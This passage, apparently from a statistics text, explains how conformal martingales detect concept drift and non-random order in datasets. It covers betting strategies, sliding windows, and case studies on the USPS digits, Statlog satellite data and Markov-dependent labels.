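At observation 1,000, the deviation from 0.5 is 0.088 with the fixed center and 0.025 with the recomputed one. A straight-line bet's gain per observation grows with the square of this deviation, so it is about twelve times as large with the fixed center. The drift can still be detected eventually with the recomputed center, because the average of all past data keeps falling further behind the current data.

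A model that learns only from recent data can hide the drift. If each forecast is the average of the previous 100 observations, it is always too low by 0.05. The errors keep the same distribution, so their ranks show no trend. The forecasts remain good, but a user who wants to detect the drift has to monitor a frozen model instead. Neighboring forecasts also share 99 of their 100 observations, so the errors are dependent and the guarantee against false alarms fails, as it did for the overlapping 96-step forecasts.

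### Bets for slow change

At the start of a drift the p-values are almost uniform, so a large bet loses wealth. The table shows when the log wealth reaches 3 nats on average, for a drift of λ = 0.001 from the first observation and a growing reference set.

| Bet | Observations until the wealth reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| Ideal bet at every step | About 420 |
| Straight line with a slope that rises with the drift | About 420 |
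| Straight line, ε = 0.4 throughout | About 470 |
| Straight line, ε = 0.2 | About 520 |
| Straight line, ε = 0.1 | About 680 |
| Straight line, ε = 1 | About 660 |

A moderate constant bet does almost as well as the ideal one. The bet with ε = 1 eventually succeeds too, but only after the wealth falls to about a thousandth of its starting value, around observation 300. The best ε depends on the speed of the drift, so the gambler can again divide her money among several values.

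Bets that adapt have to estimate the slope from past p-values, and their performance depends on how many they use. Suppose 10,000 stable observations come before the drift. After 500 observations of drift, a slope estimated from all past p-values is only about a fortieth of the right one, because nearly all of those p-values are uniform. A slope estimated from the last 100 is about 90% of the right one, but it is also noisy. On stable data, the noise lowers the log of the martingale by about 0.005 nats per observation, or 50 nats over the 10,000. An estimate from the last 1,000 reduces that loss to a tenth but responds too slowly to a drift that has lasted only 500 observations.

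Volkhonskiy and colleagues used short memories because longer ones delayed the detection of jumps. For slow change, a longer memory is better, as long as it does not reach far back into the stable period. Similarly, Hallberg Szabadváry recommends a high jumping rate (the share of money that a Jumper moves between its accounts at each step) for abrupt changes and a low one for gradual drift. Since users rarely know how fast a change will be, he recommends the Composite Legendre Jumper, which uses five rates from 0.0001 to 1. He tested it only on the wine data, where he describes the changes as abrupt, so he did not test his advice about gradual drift.

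*Using inductive conformal martingales for addressing concept drift in data stream classification* (Eliades and Papadopoulos, 2021) addresses the wealth a martingale loses during stable periods. The method used a histogram of past p-values as the bet and was tested on the synthetic streams STAGGER and SEA and on ELEC, a record of an electricity market. It stopped the wealth from falling below a small minimum, which amounts to giving the gambler free money whenever she is nearly broke. This invalidated the guarantee against false alarms, as Eliades and Papadopoulos acknowledged a year later.

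Their replacement, the Cautious betting function, starts from an existing betting function, such as the histogram, and uses its bets only some of the time. It tracks the wealth the existing function would have from betting on every p-value, and divides the current value by the lowest value in a recent window. If the ratio is above a threshold, it places the same bet as the existing function. Otherwise it does not bet. This decision depends only on past p-values, so the resulting wealth is a valid martingale. Eliades and Papadopoulos combined this rule with histogram and kernel bets and compared it with the original bets and other drift detectors on five datasets. *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (Eliades and Papadopoulos, 2024) extended the rule to several density estimators at once.

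Under drift, the threshold delays detection only slightly, because the second player misses evidence from the early period, when it is still growing slowly. If she waits until the first player has multiplied his money by 5, she misses 1.6 nats of evidence. With ideal bets and λ = 0.001, she reaches a wealth of 20 at about observation 480 instead of 420.

The window can delay detection much more. With λ = 0.0001, the first player needs about 1,600 observations to multiply his money by 5, but he can't do so within 100 observations until about observation 3,600. If the second player looks back only 100 observations, she reaches 20 at about observation 3,750 instead of 2,200. It is therefore better to use a short window for jumps and a long one for slow drift.

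Another approach is to vary the models instead of the bets. Papadopoulos and a co-author train ten classifiers on different numbers of examples, run a martingale on each and predict by majority vote. The martingales receive different p-values, so they may raise alarms at different times, and finding the exact moment of change matters less.

### Discarding old reference data

A user who expects the process to keep changing may want to drop, or "forget", old observations from the reference set. Vovk uses "forgetting" in two other senses, neither of which removes old observations. In the first, the gambler may see the p-values but not the observations. In the second, a statistician who trusts the exchangeability assumption keeps the collection of observations but forgets their order. The order is uninformative under that assumption, but a test of the assumption relies on it.

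A sliding window discards old scores by ranking each new score only among the last w scores. Each p-value is still uniform under exchangeability, but the p-values are no longer independent. With w = 2, the p-value is above one half exactly when the newest score exceeds the previous one. After one increase, the next score is higher again with probability only 1/3, because the previous score was already the higher of two. A gambler who bets on the direction reversing multiplies her wealth by 4/3 two thirds of the time and by 2/3 otherwise. Her log wealth grows by 0.057 nats per observation on average, so she reaches 20 times her starting wealth after about 50 observations, even though the distribution has not changed. A longer window weakens the dependence without removing it.

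Discarding the whole reference set at times fixed in advance preserves the guarantee. Under exchangeability, the order of the scores within one block is independent of the order within the next, so all the p-values remain independent and uniform, and the gambler can carry her wealth from block to block. But the first p-value in each block carries no information about the data, and a jump that happens exactly between two blocks cannot be detected.

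Short blocks also lose most of the evidence of slow drift, because the evidence in a block grows with the cube of its length. With λ = 0.001, a block of 1,000 observations contains about 40 nats of evidence and a block of 100 contains about 0.04. A sliding window has a similar effect because the lag between the newest score and the reference set stops growing once the window is full. With a window of 100, the average p-value stays at about 0.51 for as long as the drift lasts.

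When regimes recur, old data make it harder to detect each switch quickly. If the mean alternates between 0 and 1 in blocks of 500 observations, a gambler who knows the right bet needs about 27 observations after a switch to gain 3 nats with the full reference set, but about six if the set contains only scores from the regime that has just ended. A reset at the right moment would achieve this faster detection, but resets at fixed times will often come just before or just after a switch, and resets triggered by the raw data invalidate the guarantee.

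## Non-random order in datasets assumed to be stationary

A conformal martingale can also run over a finished dataset in file order. Researchers usually treat benchmark records as independent draws from one distribution, and Vovk notes that the standard performance guarantees for prediction algorithms depend on this assumption. If the martingale's wealth becomes large, the order of the records carries information that the order of independent draws would not.

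### The USPS digits

The first benchmark to fail this test was the USPS collection of handwritten digits, on which Vovk and colleagues reported a wealth above 10¹⁸ in 2003. In Vovk's later account of the experiment, the score is an image's distance to the nearest image of the same digit divided by its distance to the nearest image of a different digit. An image that resembles the wrong digit has a high score and, here, a p-value near 0.

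The bets are power functions, κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. These bets make money only if small p-values are common, so she wins if new images keep looking stranger than the earlier ones. If she spreads her money evenly over all values of κ, a strategy called the simple mixture, she ends with about 2 × 10¹⁰. The strategy that passed 10¹⁸ also changes κ along the way and sometimes stops betting. Its advantage of eight orders of magnitude suggests that the order is further from random in some parts of the file than in others.

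Joining the original training and test sets can't be the only cause of the non-random order. Vovk judges from the curve that a digit classifier would definitely need retraining after about 2,400 images, which is well before the end of the 7,291-image training set. According to the counts in a description of the file at Florida State University, zeros make up 16.4% of the training set and 17.9% of the test set, and sevens make up 8.8% and 7.3%. A chi-squared test on all ten digits gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the class frequencies may well be the same in both sets. The evidence against randomness that Vovk later found in the labels alone therefore probably comes mostly from their order within each set.

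The digits come from ZIP codes on envelopes. If the file keeps together the digits of one code, or the codes of one region, neighboring labels depend on each other, which may explain some of the non-random order. None of the papers establishes whether this happened.

Vovk also tested the whole dataset at once. He scored every image against all the others and applied Bartels's ratio test, which measures whether neighbors in a sequence have similar ranks. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with the tangent distance, a more sophisticated distance between images. The test confirms that the order is not random but gives a single result for the whole dataset, whereas the martingale's curve also shows roughly where the evidence accumulates.

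### Shuffling as a control

Shuffling a file removes every effect of order, including a boundary between two sources, a slow change along the file and any resemblance between neighbors. It does not remove duplicates, mislabeled images or rare classes. If the martingale's wealth is huge on the original file and small on the shuffled copy, the order caused the difference.

On the shuffled USPS digits, the martingale's wealth ended near 0.01 with each of three betting strategies. By Ville's inequality, it would pass 100 on a shuffled copy at most 1% of the time, so a value that high is usually a sign of an error in the program.

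Vovk describes an error of this kind. The software he used for the tangent distance can give a different distance from image A to image B than from B to A. An efficient program computes each distance only once, say from the newer image to the older one. The newest image's score then depends only on distances measured from that image, while the scores of older images mix both directions. Because the program treats the newest image differently from the others, the p-values need not be uniform. Vovk fixed this by averaging the two distances.

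Someone who doubts the program's result can shuffle the file 99 times and run the program on each copy. If the original file produces a higher final wealth than all 99 copies, the p-value is 1/100. This test is valid for any number computed from the file, even the final wealth of a faulty martingale. But with 99 copies the p-value cannot be below 1/100, so a correct martingale that reaches 10¹⁸ provides much stronger evidence.

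### Satellite images and absences from work

*Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* tested a second benchmark, the Statlog Satellite data. Each of its 6,435 records gives the brightness of a 3 × 3 square of pixels in four spectral bands, and the label is the type of ground at the central pixel, such as red soil or a cotton crop. The paper compared the simple mixture with the plug-in martingale, which bets according to a smoothed histogram of the past p-values. Ordinary smoothing works badly near 0 and 1 because it puts some of the probability outside that range, so the method reflects the p-values about 0 and 1 before smoothing.

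| Data | Simple mixture | Plug-in martingale |
|---|---|---|
| USPS digits, original order | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| Satellite, original order | 560 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Satellite, first 1,000 records | 0.013 | 3.74 × 10¹⁵ |
| Either dataset, shuffled | About 0.01 | About 0.01 |

On the digits, the power functions already had nearly the right shape, so the plug-in martingale's flexibility only hurt its performance. The p-values of the satellite data have two peaks, and the power functions lose capital at the second. A user who had only the first 1,000 records and the simple mixture would have concluded that the records were in random order.

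A dataset in non-random order can produce high p-values as well as low ones. The paper gives the example of ideal shapes with random noise that decreases over time. Later examples then resemble their own class more closely than earlier ones did, so their p-values gather near 1.

The satellite result contradicts the dataset's documentation. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the records are in random order, and the providers removed some of them so that nobody could reconstruct the picture. If the order were random, the probability of the wealth reaching 1.8 × 10¹⁷ would be at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The missing records don't explain the result, because the remaining records would still be exchangeable if their order were random.

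The join between the 4,435 training records and the 2,000 test records doesn't explain it either, because the wealth had already reached 3.74 × 10¹⁵ after 1,000 records and grew only about 50-fold over the other 5,435. The paper doesn't identify the cause. All the records come from one area of 82 × 100 pixels, and adjacent squares share six of their nine pixels, so the order of the records may still partly reflect the picture's layout.

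Vovk's non-image example is a dataset of 740 absences at a courier company in Brazil between 2007 and 2010. The dataset has no designated label, so he used whether there was a disciplinary failure as the label and described each absence by the employee's age, education and number of children. He used the same score as for the digits and a histogram bet with ten bins, each starting with ten dummy p-values. If 100 real p-values have arrived and 20 of them are in the top bin, the bet on that bin is (10 + 20)/(10 + 10) = 1.5. The dummy p-values keep the bets close to 1 while there are few data.

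The martingale's wealth ended at 100.50 with the data in their original order and at 0.00841 after shuffling. High p-values were more common than low ones, so new absences tended to look more ordinary than earlier ones. Vovk does not suggest a cause. Evidence of non-random order appeared only after about observation 650, in the last eighth of the record.

A value of 100.50 is only just "decisive" on the scale Vovk uses, and it depends on choices he could have made differently. He says that other settings gave similar and often stronger results. One used the difference of the two distances as the score, two more attributes and 20 bins, and its final wealth was 3,446.75. If an analyst tries ten settings and reports the best, a result of 100 counts as only about 10. Fixing the ten settings in advance and averaging their final wealths avoids this problem. The average is valid even if the scores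 differ, because the length of a finished file is fixed and each final wealth has an expected value of 1 under exchangeability.

### Two kinds of disorder

In the first kind of disorder, the distribution changes along the file. This typically happens when data from different sources are joined, like the white wines followed by red ones. Slow drift during collection or sorting by some attribute has a similar effect. The p-values then tend to be high or low for long stretches, which the bets described so far can detect.

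In the second kind, called serial dependence, every record has the same distribution, but neighboring records depend on each other. For example, the temperature at a weather station is usually close to what it was an hour earlier, even if the climate is stable. Serial dependence violates exchangeability because reordering the hours would destroy the resemblance between neighbors.

The same file can fit both descriptions. Suppose 100 people write 50 digits each, and the file lists the writers one after another. If we know who wrote each digit, the distribution changes 99 times. If we know only that the writers are in random order, all the digits have the same distribution, and neighbors usually share a writer.

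Partial shuffling helps separate the two kinds. Cutting the file into blocks of 100 records and shuffling within each block removes most of the dependence between close neighbors but keeps a slow change, such as a difference between two sources. Shuffling the order of the blocks while keeping each one intact removes the slow change but keeps most of the short-range dependence.

### Bets that use earlier p-values

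Vovk and colleagues simulated serially dependent labels with a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next label depends only on the current one. Each label repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 in their easy case and 0.6 in their hard case.

If the score is the label itself, each p-value is nearly uniform on its own. In the easy case, the density of the third p-value is 1.02 in the lowest and highest thirds of the interval and 0.96 in the middle third. Over a long stream the histogram is practically flat, so any fixed bet loses capital or breaks even. A plug-in martingale estimates a flat density, so it hardly bets. The theorem that it eventually grows at least as fast as any fixed bet still holds, but it doesn't guarantee growth here because no fixed bet grows.

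The p-values are nevertheless easy to predict from one another. If the last one was in the upper half of the interval, the label was probably a 1, the next label is probably a 1 too, and the next p-value will probably be in the upper half again. The right bet on each half is twice its probability:

| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a repeated label | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Factor if the next p-value is in the same half | 1.8 | 1.2 |
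| Factor if it is in the other half | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate (nats per label) | 0.37 | 0.020 |
| Labels until the wealth reaches 20 | About 8 | About 150 |

At these rates, 10,000 labels would give a wealth of about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ in the easy case and 10⁸⁷ in the hard one. The e-process that Ramdas and colleagues built for such sequences ended at about 10¹⁶⁶⁰ and 10⁹⁰ in the single runs that Vovk and colleagues show. With 100 labels, log wealth in the hard case averages about 2 nats, which is usually too little for an alarm.

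Evidence of serial dependence doesn't fade, unlike evidence of a jump, because the scores have the same distribution throughout. A conformal martingale can therefore detect serial dependence even if it was present from the first record.

The Simple Jumper also uses past p-values, but it did poorly at all three jumping rates that Vovk and colleagues tried. Runs of equal labels average ten labels in the easy case and only two and a half in the hard one, so most runs end before the Simple Jumper has moved much of its capital between betting strategies.

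Guessing the last label from the last p-value can give the wrong label. If 60% of the labels so far are zeros, a p-value of 0.55 belongs to a zero, but the simple rule treats it as a 1. After 100 labels in the easy case, the share of ones typically differs from one half by about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for independent coin flips, because long runs of the same label make the share vary more. This probably explains why the simple rule's performance dropped most in short streams from the easy case.

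The more careful strategy, which practically matched the benchmark, keeps a probability for every possible number of ones so far and for both possible values of the last label. It updates these probabilities after each p-value and bets on the resulting prediction. Vovk and colleagues built it for one known chain, whereas the e-process has to allow for all possible chains. If the true chain is unknown, they suggest averaging over a grid of possible chains.

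The e-process doesn't work for continuous measurements such as temperatures. It compares the alternative with whichever constant distribution fits the data best, and here that distribution puts all its probability on exactly the values that occurred. No realistic alternative can fit as well, so the e-process falls to zero. Conformal p-values avoid this problem because they depend only on ranks.

### An autoregressive comparison

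In February 2026, Shaer and colleagues tested three methods on data from an autoregressive process with coefficient 0.7, meaning each value was 0.7 times the previous one plus independent standard normal noise. Over 100 streams, their fixed-reference martingale detected the serial dependence fastest, followed by the ordinary conformal martingale. A method called pairwise betting was much slower.

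Saha and Ramdas introduced pairwise betting in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023). The gambler takes the observations two at a time, sees each pair's values without their order, and bets on the order. Under exchangeability, both orders are equally probable. Suppose the previous value is 2 and the next two are 1.4 and −0.5. Under an autoregressive model with a coefficient of 0.7, the order 1.4, −0.5 is about nine times as probable as the reverse, so she bets in a way that multiplies her wealth by 1.81 if this order is correct and by 0.19 if it isn't.

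Saha and Ramdas prove that the method detects Markov dependence in binary sequences. According to Shaer and colleagues, its detection was delayed in the comparison because it had to estimate the coefficient and the noise from the stream and because it places only one bet for every two observations.

The experiment doesn't isolate serial dependence, because the distribution of individual values also changed. Both martingales started with 1,000 reference scores from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but the autoregressive process has variance 1/(1 − 0.7²) = 1.96, so its standard deviation is 1.4. The stream diverges from independent standard normal data by 0.48 nats per observation, of which 0.14 come from the wider spread and 0.34 from the dependence. Noise with variance 0.51 instead of 1 would have kept the standard deviation at 1 and tested dependence alone.

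Both martingales used linear bets, which can't gain directly from a wider spread but can gain when the average p-value wanders. In this process, the average over a long stretch typically strays from 0.5 about 2.7 times as far as it would for independent uniform p-values. A betting rule that learns its slope as it goes can treat such a departure as a shift in the mean and gain for as long as it lasts.

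A bet based on the previous p-value would use the dependence directly. If the spread had stayed the same, two successive values would fall in the same half of their distribution with probability 0.75. With the rule for binary labels, which uses factors of 1.49 and 0.51, the martingale would then gain about 0.13 nats per observation and reach 20 after about 24 observations. Shaer and colleagues did not include such a conformal martingale, so their ranking doesn't show how conformal martingales with suitable bets compare with pairwise betting.

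### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm on a finished file does not identify the records at fault. Each p-value compares a record with the ones before it, so the records that look strange are the later ones. The white wines would have looked strange if they had come second. The wealth curve can also mislead about where the disorder ends. In one of the wine runs of Vovk and colleagues, which used absolute residuals, the wealth stopped growing around observation 2,000 because the red wines had become the norm by then, although they continued to the end of the stream.

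The alarm also does not establish that a model trained on the data performs worse. The score for the digits is above 1 exactly when the nearest other image shows a different digit, which is when a nearest-neighbor classifier would misclassify the image. If the scores rise from about 0.5 to about 0.7 along the file, new images rank as stranger and the wealth can become very large, but the classifier makes no additional mistakes.

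If someone splits the satellite records at random into training and test sets, overlapping squares end up in both, and the test error will probably be lower than on a picture of a different area. The shuffled file is exchangeable, so a conformal martingale is not expected to grow on it. Serial dependence also reduces the information in a file. In the easy Markov case, 10,000 labels estimate the frequency of ones about as precisely as 1,100 independent labels.

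The analyst can't tell from the ranks why the records are in this order. Someone may have sorted them, a program may have processed the envelopes in batches, or the noise may have decreased as the equipment improved. To find out, she has to look at how the data were collected or test a specific suspicion, for example by running a label-only martingale if she thinks someone sorted the file by class.
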